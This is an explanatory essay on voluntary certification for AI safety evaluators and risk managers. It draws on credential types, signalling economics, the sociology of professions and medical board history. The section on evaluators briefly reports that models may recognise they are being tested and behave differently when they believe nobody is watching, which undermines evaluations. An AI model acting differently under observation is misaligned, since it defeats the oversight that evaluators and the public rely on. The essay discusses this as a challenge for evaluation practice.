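# Voluntary professional certification for AI safety evaluators and managers

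## What a voluntary credential is, and who would hold one in AI safety

Professional certification is an organisation's statement that a named person has passed its assessment and can do a particular kind of work to a set standard. It is voluntary if people may legally do the same work without it. Project managers, fundraisers and network engineers have had such credentials for decades. The people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the people inside companies who keep the risks of those systems under control, are newer groups and have nothing as settled. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised to support a profession of AI assurance, the wider activity of measuring and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. It listed certification or registration of individuals as a later step.

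### Six kinds of credential

A certificate of course completion shows that someone finished a course, and it does not expire. Some courses require only attendance. Others end in a test that covers only what the course taught, and the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, in *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program*, reserves the term "assessment-based certificate" for certificates from these courses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, a guide to the credential questions in a US household survey, gives the example of a digital arts certificate from an online university.

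To certify a person, a certification body runs an assessment that is independent of any course and covers the occupation broadly, so it doesn't matter where the candidate learned the work. Holders must renew the credential periodically, and the body can withdraw it. Project management certification, a familiar example, carries no legal authority, and a company can assign a project to someone who isn't certified.

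Certificates and certifications often work together. In the University of Washington's *What's the Difference Between a Certificate and a Certification?*, a wetland scientist says her university certificate counts as continuing education towards the Professional Wetland Scientist designation, which also requires five years of related work. A credential's name is not a reliable guide to which kind it is. *Professional Certification vs Certificate Program*, a guide from the American speech and hearing association (ASHA), warns that course providers often mistakenly call their programmes certifications. ASHA's own Certificate of Clinical Competence is a certification, despite its name.

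Registration puts a practitioner's name on a list. It may be required to practise, as it is for British nurses, or voluntary, as it is for British counsellors, and it may involve a hard examination or only a form and a fee. A client therefore learns little from the word "registered" alone.

A protected title is a name that only certain people may legally use, though anyone may do the work. In Britain, for example, anyone may draw up plans for a house, but only a person on the statutory register may practise under the name "architect".

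Chartered status is a credential used mainly in Britain and the Commonwealth. A professional body with a royal charter, a formal grant of standing from the Crown, confers the status on members after experienced colleagues have judged their record. Chartered engineers are the best-known example, though most engineering work is open to people without the title. Chartered status is a peer-conferred credential because practitioners of the same work, rather than the state, set the standard and judge who meets it.

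A licence is legal permission, and a person without one may not do the work at all. American cosmetologists and schoolteachers need licences.

Credentials range from the purely voluntary to licences required by law. When Bureau of Labor Statistics survey interviewers ask whether a job requires a credential, a yes can mean that the law requires it, as in medicine, or that the employer does, as with some computer maintenance certifications. If no law requires a credential but employers or clients seldom hire without it, it is a de facto requirement. Employers can also prefer a credential without requiring it. According to one account in the University of Washington guide, more and more job descriptions include the words "CFRE preferred", referring to the Certified Fund Raising Executive credential.

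Official usage does not always match these definitions, which can mislead readers of AI policy papers. The UK government describes "professional certification" as a chance to develop knowledge, ideally with an accredited trainer, and "professional registration" as the assessment of skills a person already has. Registration in this sense is close to what the Institute for Credentialing Excellence means by certification. The American survey sorts credentials by issuer, so it counts a respondent with any government-issued credential as licensed, even if the credential was never legally required.

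### The accreditation chain

A certification is worth about as much as the assessment behind it, but few clients can inspect that assessment themselves. An accreditation body therefore examines the certification body, which assesses individuals and gives them a credential to show employers or clients. In the United States, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies accredits certification programmes that comply with its standards, according to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *What is Accreditation?*. In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation service, does this work. ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for bodies that certify people.

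The accreditation body checks whether the certifier works competently, impartially and consistently, but does not assess candidates itself. It cannot make people in a young field agree on what competence is, and a well-run examination might still test the wrong things.

The UK government reported in September 2025 that certifications in AI assurance were already on the market, that their quality was difficult to determine, and that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Some may have been good, but buyers had no independent way to check.

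### A person, a firm, a process or a system

When a company advertises "certified" AI safety work, the mark could belong to any of four things.

| What carries the mark | What the mark attests | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | An individual meets a standard of competence | Project management certification | Whether the person gets the time and access to do the job well |
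| A firm | An organisation does its work competently and impartially | UKAS accreditation of a testing laboratory | Which members of staff do the work |
| An assurance process | A method follows a technical standard | A possible certification of bias audits against ISO/IEC 24027 | Whether the user of the method has good judgement |
| An AI system | A product meets set requirements | Common Criteria certification, from the neighbouring field of cybersecurity | Whether the result still holds after the next update |

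The UK government compared certifying AI assurance processes, accrediting assurance firms and certifying individuals, and decided that individuals were the most promising place to start. Its review did not cover the certification of AI products. Standards for assurance processes were new, and firms tend to combine processes differently for each client. Officials also worried that certifying a process could suggest a consensus that did not exist, and then make the method hard to change as practice improved. The time needed was another concern, since a 2021 survey found that Common Criteria approval took six months to a year on average. Firms offered such varied services that general requirements for accrediting them would be hard to write. Certifying individuals would still require training courses and qualifications that barely exist yet, and the government thought it might be premature to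 set up a regulated professional body straight away.

A lasting certification is a poor fit for AI systems because developers keep changing them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A person's skills presumably go out of date more slowly, though how much more slowly is an open question in this field.

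ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are often misunderstood. They cover a company's management system for AI, meaning the procedures it uses to govern its AI work. They do not certify that any individual employee is competent or that any individual model is safe.

### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator tests AI systems, or examines a developer's safety practices, and reports the findings. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms for this work. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment means either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

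Before testing a model, an evaluator chooses an ability or behaviour to test, identifies the harm it could lead to, and decides what result would be worrying. This plan has to fit the time available, which may be very short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release in 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. A voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

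The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. The evaluator writes and rewrites prompts, gives the model tools such as a code interpreter, lets it try a task many times, and sometimes trains it further. Poor elicitation understates the model's ability, which is the dangerous kind of error in safety work. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a system misbehave, carries the same risk because its success depends on the tester's skill. Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

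Judging the results is a separate skill. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the test was broken, and it may succeed because the questions were in its training data. It may also have recognised that it was being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. The evaluator then writes a report, which should set out the method, the evaluator's access to the model and the limits of the findings, so that the developer can fix problems and outsiders can decide how much weight to give the result.

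An evaluator who assesses an organisation reads its policies and governance records, interviews its staff, and compares what it has promised with what it does. The job may involve little direct work with models.

All this work may not belong to one occupation. Research by the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI, found that AI auditors all need to understand risks and mitigations, legal and ethical compliance, and the sector. Governance auditors also needed more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors needed deeper knowledge of complex systems. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, call for an even wider range of expertise, from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from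 killing us all. No pressure*. Nobody has expertise in all of these fields, so any credential for evaluators has to settle early on whether to certify generalists or several kinds of specialist.

### What an AI safety manager does

An AI safety manager works inside an organisation and is responsible for identifying and controlling the risks of its AI systems. The basic tool is the risk register, a running list of what could go wrong, how likely and serious each risk is, which safeguard addresses it, and who in the company is responsible for it. Before a release, the manager sets conditions, such as the tests a model has to pass and the groups that may use it first. If an evaluator reports that a new model is good at hacking, the manager decides, or advises the executive who decides, whether to make the model refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, or postpone the launch. After the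 release, the manager watches for incidents and is accountable for them.

The law already defines part of this job at the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires certain developers of advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident. A state panel wants to cut this to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would give a manager much less time to work out what had happened before reporting it.

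In a company that uses AI but doesn't build it, the job involves more record-keeping. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) summarises questions that American insurance regulators have drafted for their examiners to ask insurers. Some cover whether the employee who reviews an AI system's decisions has real authority to reverse them and enough experience to judge the tool, and how often reversals happen. The examiners can ask for documents to back up the answers, so someone at the insurer has to keep those records.

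The manager also faces pressure from colleagues. Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams at developers can face demands to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An examination could test whether a candidate recognises a premature sign-off, but it is much harder to test whether they would refuse to give one a week before launch.

### Where they work

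Developers employ both evaluators and managers. Outside the developers, many evaluators of the most capable models work for non-profits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Commercial firms do this work too. The British Standards Institution tests algorithms and datasets for clients, and staff from the consultancy Accenture are to work inside Anthropic under one of the pledges developers made in 2026 to embed outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments, and both have found problems before release that the developers then fixed. Insurers, banks and hospitals that deploy AI mainly need managers.

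The UK government counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated that the sector employs 12,500 people. Those figures cover every kind of AI assurance, and independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of them. The number of people who test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, must be far smaller.

### Why clients find competence hard to judge

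The client of an AI evaluator may never learn whether the evaluator was any good, whereas a homeowner can usually judge a roofer within a winter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy (2026) write in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. A careful evaluator can therefore reach a conclusion that proves wrong in the real world, while a careless one can be right by luck. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is especially hard to interpret, because the result looks the same whether the model lacks the capability or the evaluator failed to elicit it.

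Clients can see little of an evaluator's past work, which would normally help them choose. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically work under confidential contracts, and that developers' published reports often omit the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Clients cannot rely on qualifications either. Assurance firms told the UK government that they rely on training auditors in-house, and officials could not yet specify which combination of skills the work requires.

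Managers are hard to judge for a different reason. They succeed when incidents do not happen, but an employer can hardly tell whether the absence of incidents is due to good management, a harmless product or a lucky year.

Clients differ in how well they can judge an evaluator's work. A frontier developer has its own evaluators, who can judge a visitor's work closely. A hospital or government department that relies on the visitor's report usually cannot. Such organizations seem to have the most use for a credential, but they are often not the ones who hire the evaluator. They also need to know about more than competence, because a highly skilled evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill as easily as a poor one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in.

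### The legal position in November 2026

As of mid-November 2026, there is no general licence for evaluating the safety of AI systems or managing their risks. The closest thing to one is California's registry of AI auditors, which will be compulsory from January 2029 for anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI rules. The registration requirements listed in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) do not include an examination. A California state report of 16 November 2026 went further and recommended licences for independent verification organisations, not for the individuals who work for them. That recommendation has no legal force unless legislators act on it, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes.

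## What theories of markets and professions predict

Economists who study credentials usually start from a buyer who cannot tell good work from bad, while sociologists start from the practitioners, who want a say in who does their work and on what terms. Both mostly had older occupations in mind, such as medicine, law and accountancy, so their conclusions apply to AI evaluators only by analogy. The two groups also disagree about when people will take up a voluntary credential.

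### Hidden quality and signals

A market can fail completely when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold at any price.

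Likewise, if clients of AI evaluators can't tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, they will pay a fee based on average quality. The careful evaluator spends more hours on each job and probably has good offers elsewhere, and so is likely to leave first. Akerlof added that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers, so each seller has less reason to provide it.

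Akerlof also listed institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certification. A guarantee is hard to offer in AI evaluation because the client may never find out that a report was wrong. Brand names are more practical. A client who trusts METR or the UK AI Security Institute may not care what credentials the organisation's staff hold. An employer's reputation can therefore substitute for a personal credential, which is probably worth most to people who work alone or for little-known firms.

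Akerlof's argument explains why clients might want a credential, but not why it would be evidence of competence, since incompetent people also want to look competent. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, supplied the missing condition, which is that a signal can distinguish able people from others only if able people can acquire it with less money or effort. By a signal, he meant something that people can spend money or effort to change about themselves, such as their education.

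In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education adds nothing to what anyone produces, but a given amount of it costs the less productive workers twice as much in money, time and effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, while the more productive ones spend only 0.75 and do. Employers then find that the educated workers are worth 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the workers just as well, but higher ones waste more effort.

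The same workers can also all end up without education. If the two groups are equally large and employers assume that a worker without education is of average productivity, they will pay that worker 1.5. The more productive workers would then gain only 0.5 from an education that costs them 0.75, so they don't get it, and employers never see any evidence that might change their minds. Spence found a third possibility, in which employers ask for so little education that everybody meets the requirement. Employers then learn nothing from the requirement, but any worker who didn't meet it would lose more in pay than the education costs.

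In Spence's model, employers learn how good each worker is some time after hiring and correct their beliefs. This correction is weak in AI safety. If clients never learn whether an evaluation was sound, a worthless credential can keep its good reputation for years, and a good credential may take years to gain one.

### A worked example of uptake

Suppose that 1,000 people offer to evaluate AI systems and half of them are competent. They all take an examination that 90% of the competent candidates and 30% of the others pass. (These figures are invented, but real examinations also fail some competent candidates and pass some incompetent ones.) Then 450 competent people and 150 others earn the credential, so a holder has a 75% chance of being competent. Of the 400 people who fail, only 50 are competent, or 12.5%, so an employer would be right to worry about an applicant without the credential.

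Now suppose that only a fifth of the 1,000, chosen at random, take the examination. Of these 200 candidates, 90 competent people and 30 others pass, so the probability that a holder is competent is still 0.75. Of the 880 non-holders, 410 are competent, a probability of about 0.47, compared with the 0.5 the employer would have assumed without any examination. The employer learns almost nothing from a missing credential, because most people without one never took the examination.

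| Share who sit the examination | Holders | Probability that a holder is competent | Probability that a non-holder is competent | Competent people whom an employer excludes by requiring the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 410 of 500 |
| 50% | 300 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 275 of 500 |
| 80% | 480 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 140 of 500 |
| 100% | 600 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 50 of 500 |

The last column shows why employers seldom require a new credential, even a good one. At 20% uptake, an employer who required it would turn away more than four-fifths of the competent people in the field.

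The pay gap between holders and non-holders widens as uptake grows, so each person who takes the examination gives others more reason to take it, and past some point uptake can keep growing on its own. Suppose an employer would pay $40,000 more, over the life of the credential, for someone certain to be competent than for someone certain not to be, and pays in proportion for the probabilities in between. Taking the examination costs $25,000 in fees and study time, and people know whether they are competent. Incompetent people have a 30% chance of passing and can expect to gain at most about $11,000, so they don't take it, and every holder is competent.

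A competent person's expected gain from certification depends on how many other competent people sit the examination. If hardly any do, a non-holder has an even chance of being competent, so the credential adds $20,000 in pay. Allowing for the one-in-ten risk of failing, the expected gain is $18,000, which is less than the cost. If all of them sit it, a non-holder's chance of being competent falls to about 9% and the expected gain rises to about $33,000. The break-even point is roughly 62% participation among competent people. With the same quality of test, candidates can expect to lose money and uptake dwindles if participation is below that level, while uptake grows until every competent person has sat the examination if it is above.

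If the examination cost less than $18,000, a competent person would gain by sitting it even if no one else did, so there would be no tipping threshold to cross. At $5,000, however, incompetent people would sit it too, since even a 30% chance of passing would be worth the money, and the probability that a holder is competent would drop back to 0.75. Where there is a threshold, a few large employers that want the credential to spread could help it across by paying the cost for their staff, or by announcing together that they will require the credential from a certain date.

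The example's figure of 0.75 is generous to the credential, because it holds only if the people who sit the examination are, on the whole, as good as those who don't. In a small field, the best evaluators may already be well known and see no reason to prove themselves. If only 30% of candidates were competent, the probability that a holder was competent would be 0.56, which is too low to be of much use to an employer. Early candidates for an AI credential may well be newcomers and career changers, in which case its organisers would need to persuade some respected people to sit the examination early.

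Not everyone benefits once a credential has become the norm. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse and leave welfare quite low, mostly through its effect on the market rather than its direct cost. In the example, certification would hurt the 50 competent candidates who failed the exam on a bad day.

### Certification or a licence

If clients cannot judge competence, a government could go further than certification and forbid uncertified people to practise. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, made the best-known case against such licensing. He compared it with certification by a government agency, which most American states then used for accountants. He doubted that the agency was usually necessary, since private bodies could certify people and products themselves.

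Friedman's main argument was that certification addresses almost all of the usual case for licensing. If people know too little to choose a good practitioner, a certificate gives them the information they need. Anyone who still prefers an uncertified practitioner has made an informed choice. Certification also limits the harm a profession can do by keeping newcomers out. If certified practitioners make entry too hard and their prices rise too far, clients can hire uncertified ones, which licensing would prevent. Friedman called certification a "half-way house" for this reason, but he did not expect it to be stable. He thought practitioners would always press to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing, because they care far more about the rules of their trade than their customers do.

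Friedman accepted one argument for licences in principle. If an incompetent doctor harms only the patient, that is a matter between the two of them, but a doctor who lets an epidemic start harms people who never chose that doctor. This argument seems to fit the evaluation of frontier models rather well, because if an evaluator misses a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the victims will not be the evaluator's clients. A company that checks a chatbot for its own internal use is much closer to the case where only the patient is harmed. Friedman's reasoning could therefore support voluntary certification for most AI assurance and something stricter for a small part of it.

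Economists have replied to Friedman on other grounds. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland examined the effect of a minimum standard in Akerlof's market. If buyers pay for average quality, the worst suppliers lower the price for everyone else. Excluding them raises the average, which makes it worthwhile for better suppliers to stay. Leland argued that a minimum standard is most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality and where higher quality costs little more to provide. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high.

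Leland's conclusion depends on his assumptions. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that hidden quality generally produces a lemons market and that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But with decreasing opportunity costs for suppliers (what they give up to do a job), Metzger could no longer show that quality is generally too low or that licensing is always desirable. Evidence that clients can't judge quality is therefore not enough to justify a licence.

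Carl Shapiro made a different reply in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986). He treated quality as depending on how much care practitioners choose to take on each job, whereas Akerlof and Leland treated it as a fixed trait of the supplier. Training makes good work cheaper to produce, so well-trained people are less tempted to do poor work. A licence that requires a minimum of training can therefore raise the quality of service, even if the final examination reveals little about the candidates. This benefits clients who value quality highly and harms those who would have been content with basic, cheap service.

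Both replies point to a limit of voluntary credentials. A certification body can vouch for the skill of people who apply and can make them study, but it cannot remove the worst practitioners from the market or train people who don't apply.

### What a certifier has reason to reveal

The worked example assumed that the certification body runs an honest test, but a body that depends on candidates' fees might prefer another kind. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that can discover the true quality of what sellers offer and choose how much to tell buyers. In the class of markets he studied, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

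Sellers pay for a certificate that conveys little because buyers think the worst of anyone without one. Suppose employers assume that any of the 1,000 evaluators without a certificate is incompetent. The certifier could drop the examination and pass everyone. Employers would then treat a holder as average, which is worth $20,000 more to an evaluator than being thought incompetent, so all 1,000 would pay up to that amount. The certifier would collect as much as $20 million without giving employers any information. If it ran the honest examination and charged the most that competent candidates would pay, it would collect about $16 million from 500 of them. Employers would know that the certificate means little, but evaluators would still buy it to avoid being thought incompetent.

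A new credential could not be run with lax standards, because employers don't yet think badly of people who lack it. A certification body may start out strict to earn a reputation, then have good financial reasons to relax its standards once employers expect the credential. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about candidates.

Later work is more favorable to certifiers. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose the quality of their product and finds that a certifier gives them more reason to supply quality, though they still supply less than they would if buyers could see everything. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) finds that even a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public should avoid exact grades at the lower end when certification is voluntary. Sellers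 with mediocre results will not pay to publish them, but some will pay for a label that groups them with others. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the exact consumption.

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who do not know their own quality before they apply for certification. Better sellers have more to lose by selling too cheaply. In this model, a profit-seeking certifier offers a precise certificate at a fee so high that only some sellers buy it. A less precise certificate would sell more widely and leave the market better informed overall. The paper compares American municipal bonds, only about half of which carry a finely graded credit rating, with dishwashers, where the much coarser Energy Star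 label covers 96% of the US market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. For AI evaluators, the model supports a simple pass mark at a moderate fee over a detailed published score.

These results show why it matters who owns a certification body and who pays it. They are about incentives, so experiments are needed to find out how strict actual certifiers are.

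### How occupations become professions

Sociologists have been more interested in the people who set up the test than in the test itself. Harold Wilensky, in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), compared the histories of 18 American occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time. They start a training school, which eventually becomes part of a university. They form a professional association, first locally and then nationally. Towards the end, they win legal protection for the work or the title and adopt a formal code of ethics.

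AI evaluation does not follow this order closely. People do the work full time but have no common training, and a compulsory register of AI auditors is already coming in California. Wilensky allowed for exceptions, and he doubted that most occupations would complete the sequence. He thought an occupation needs knowledge that is neither too vague nor too narrow. If its vocabulary sounds familiar to everyone, outsiders will not accept that the work takes an expert. If most people could learn the work as a set of rules, it will not stay exclusive for long. AI safety managers may have the first problem, since much of their work sounds like ordinary management. People who only run standard benchmarks are likely to have the second, particularly as AI systems learn to run them.

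Other sociologists saw self-interest behind the sequence. They call it closure, in which a group secures advantages for itself by restricting who may share them. Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), described professions as a collective effort to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. To succeed, practitioners must first agree on what the knowledge is and train newcomers in the same way, so that the public learns to expect a standard product. On this account, a credential for AI evaluators would be premature while leading evaluators disagree about what a good evaluation is.

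Kim Weeden's *Why Do Some Occupations Pay More than Others?* (2002) distinguishes several ways closure can work. An occupation can restrict the supply of practitioners, increase demand for their services, steer existing demand towards its own members, or signal the quality of their work. Weeden treated voluntary certification, licences, educational credentials, associations and unions as methods of closure, and measured how each relates to pay. Voluntary certification restricts supply only weakly, because uncertified people can carry on working. It has to operate mainly by steering demand and signalling quality, which brings the sociologists' account close to Spence's.

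Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions should be studied together because they compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem, and one profession's gain is usually another's loss. They press their claims in three places. In the workplace, they do so by doing the work day after day, though job titles matter less there because busy colleagues pick up each other's tasks. In public, they try to persuade people that certain problems naturally belong to them. In law, they seek formal rights, which are slow to win and change.

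A credential for AI evaluators would compete with established professions for the same work. Cybersecurity testers can say that red-teaming a model is an extension of what they already do. Accountants can say the same about auditing a company's safety procedures, and privacy and compliance officers about much of the AI safety manager's job. These groups already have associations, examinations and employers who know them. Abbott's work suggests that a new credential could fail even if evaluators are badly needed, because an older profession could add an AI module to its own qualification and keep the work.

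In the older accounts, professionalization generally ends with the state granting protection. Daniel Muzio and colleagues described another route in *Towards Corporate Professionalization* (2011), a study of project management, management consultancy and executive search. The associations in these fields seek recognition from employers and clients. They admit firms as well as individuals, define competence by what people can do at work, and organise across borders because their largest clients do. An association that succeeds has a credential that large companies ask for, whether or not the law requires it. Management consulting shows that success is far from certain.

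Corporate professionalization looks like the most realistic route for AI safety managers, since their employers are also the people who want to know whether they are competent. It suits evaluators less well, because their main clients are often the developers whose models they test. If a credential depends on developers for recognition, it may come to favor evaluators whom developers find convenient. Insurers, governments and companies that buy AI systems would be safer sponsors, but they have less influence over who evaluates frontier models.

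### Decoupling in AI certification

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the economic argument to AI and distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover a credence attribute, such as whether a system is biased, only through repeated observation or at great cost. They can't discover a Potemkin attribute, such as whether a developer tested its system rigorously before release, without inside information. A certification body can help with both, but it can check Potemkin attributes only if someone gives it inside access.

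They also described two ways certification fails. In symbol-substance decoupling, the certificate is inaccurate because it goes to people or products that don't meet the criteria or is denied to some that do. An evaluator who got certified by cheating in the examination would be an example. In means-ends decoupling, holders meet the criteria, but the criteria don't achieve the programme's purpose. Stricter invigilation would not help if, for example, the examination tested knowledge of AI laws and standards but certified evaluators still couldn't tell whether a model had passed a safety test because it was safe or because the test was broken.

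Cihon and colleagues rated four types of AI certification, three of them third-party. Third-party certification of individuals did worst of those three, with a medium rating for feasibility and low ratings for both kinds of coupling. One main reason was that knowledge goes out of date as methods in fields such as safety and explainability change quickly, and the programmes they looked at had no continuing audits or education requirements. The other was that they considered moral character important but hard to test.

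This discouraging verdict rests on little evidence. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and their examples of individual certification were a two-day executive course at Queen's University in Canada, which had not yet run, and *Elements of AI*, a free Finnish course for the general public. Both give certificates of course completion, so the low scores for coupling are better evidence about short courses than about professional certification. The objection about moral character applies to any credential.

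Cihon and colleagues concluded that voluntary programmes usually depend on demand from customers, who have to understand enough to ask for good certification and not just any certification. More than 500,000 people had signed up for the free course *Elements of AI*, yet it was unclear whether any employer cared about the certificate. People will take a free course out of curiosity, even if completing it signals nothing to employers. Government backing does not create demand either. Malta launched a voluntary certification for AI systems in summer 2020, with a dedicated government authority to run it, and had received no applications by the time of the study.

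### Where the predictions about uptake differ

The theories make different predictions about who will seek certification first. If signalling drives uptake, the first candidates should be competent people without a famous employer, whose clients cannot judge their competence. If closure drives it, established practitioners should lead, and they will probably write rules that admit themselves without an examination. Under corporate professionalization, candidates should come in groups because their employers send them and pay the fee. A new scheme's membership records would show fairly quickly which pattern held.

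The theories also differ on how hard the examination should be. In Spence's model, it has to be hard enough to deter the incompetent, and any extra difficulty is a waste. A profession seeking closure would keep making the examination harder, since scarcity benefits existing members. Large employers want to fill vacancies and would prefer an examination that most of their experienced staff can pass. A high pass rate in the early years could therefore mean that only competent people applied, or that the certification body set an easy examination because it needed the fees or the employers' goodwill.

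Economists disagree about whether competition between credentials helps. Lizzeri's result suggests that rival certifiers keep each other informative. In the worked example, however, competition would do harm, because if two equally good credentials each attract 40% of the competent evaluators, neither reaches the 62% it needs, while a single credential with all of those candidates would pass it easily. The best arrangement may be a common standard that several bodies examine against, provided that someone stops them from competing on leniency. On Abbott's theory, the most dangerous rival might be an existing credential in cybersecurity or audit rather than another AI credential.

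The theories differ most clearly in what they predict would happen if clients had better information about evaluators' work. Suppose developers began publishing evaluators' names and methods, and clients could check old findings against what later happened. On the economists' account, demand for a credential should fall, because clients could look at the record instead. Practitioners who want closure would have as much reason as before to promote the credential. On Muzio's account, demand would depend on whether large employers still found a common qualification convenient when hiring in several countries.

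The theories also differ on what a government can achieve without requiring a licence. In the signalling model, a public body can push uptake past the threshold by requiring the credential in its own contracts, and uptake may hold even if the body later drops the requirement. In Abbott's theory, official recognition changes little unless evaluators already control the work in practice and the public accepts their claim to it. Malta's experience is closer to Abbott's view, though its government offered a certificate without requiring anyone to have one.

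## Credentials that became industry-wide without a licence

Four credentials have spread through their industries without becoming legally required, although Friedman expected certified practitioners to go on to demand a licence. They are board certification in American medical specialties, the CISSP in information security, CREST's examinations in British penetration testing, and the CIPP in data privacy. Practitioners founded all four. It is hard to tell how far the credentials spread on their own, because in each case a large employer, an insurer or a regulator later wanted something the credential could supply. Most of the figures for the three newer credentials also come from the bodies that sell them.

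### American medical specialty boards

American doctors need a state licence, but it covers all of medicine, so a licensed doctor may legally work as an eye surgeon or a heart specialist without another examination. Specialty board certification is a voluntary addition to the licence. AI evaluators need no licence, so a credential for them would have to cover some of the basic training and testing that the specialty boards could leave to medical schools and licensing examinations.

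Eye doctors founded the first specialty board when they faced competition from optometrists, who were asking state legislatures for licences to test eyesight. The eye doctors wanted to show which of their own number had proper training, as Fisher and Schloss (2016) recount in *Medical specialty certification in the United States*. In 1912, a committee of ear, nose and throat doctors warned that their specialty had no recognised way in and that ignorant men who called themselves specialists would ruin its name, according to the AAO-HNS Bulletin's *A History of United States Graduate Medical Education in Otolaryngology*. The medical historian Rosemary Stevens (2011) notes in *The Back Forty* that at least two states considered special licences for surgeons in 1914. A private examination may have appealed to doctors partly because it would keep the state out, though that is an inference from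 the timing.

Three ophthalmology bodies set up a joint committee in 1914 and created the American Board of Ophthalmology in May 1916. By the board's own account, it examined ten candidates in Memphis that December and passed seven. It incorporated in 1917. The examiners were specialists themselves. In their 1919 written exam, part of which the board's newsletter Diplomate Digest has reprinted, they asked candidates to describe the development of the eyelids. Board members worked unpaid, and certificates lasted for life. The board did not try to stop people without a certificate from treating eyes.

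Other specialties copied the model. In 1933 the boards for ophthalmology, otolaryngology, dermatology, and obstetrics and gynaecology became the founding members of what is now the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, *Our Story*). Before 1940, Time's *Medicine for Specialists* reported that candidates would need an internship, three years in specialised clinics, hospitals or laboratories, at least two more years of study or practice, and an examination in both basic science and clinical work. By then there were twelve boards, and young doctors could not find enough training posts to meet the boards' requirements.

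The American Board of Internal Medicine's parent bodies kept it separate from the doctors' membership societies so that the public would trust it to set a high standard. The board began written and clinical examinations in 1936. When the American College of Physicians heard protests about the examinations in 1942, a historian of the College attributed them to members who had failed. Some at the College replied that a lack of criticism would have suggested the examiners weren't doing their job, according to I.M. Matters' *Founding ABIM, fighting World War II* (2015).

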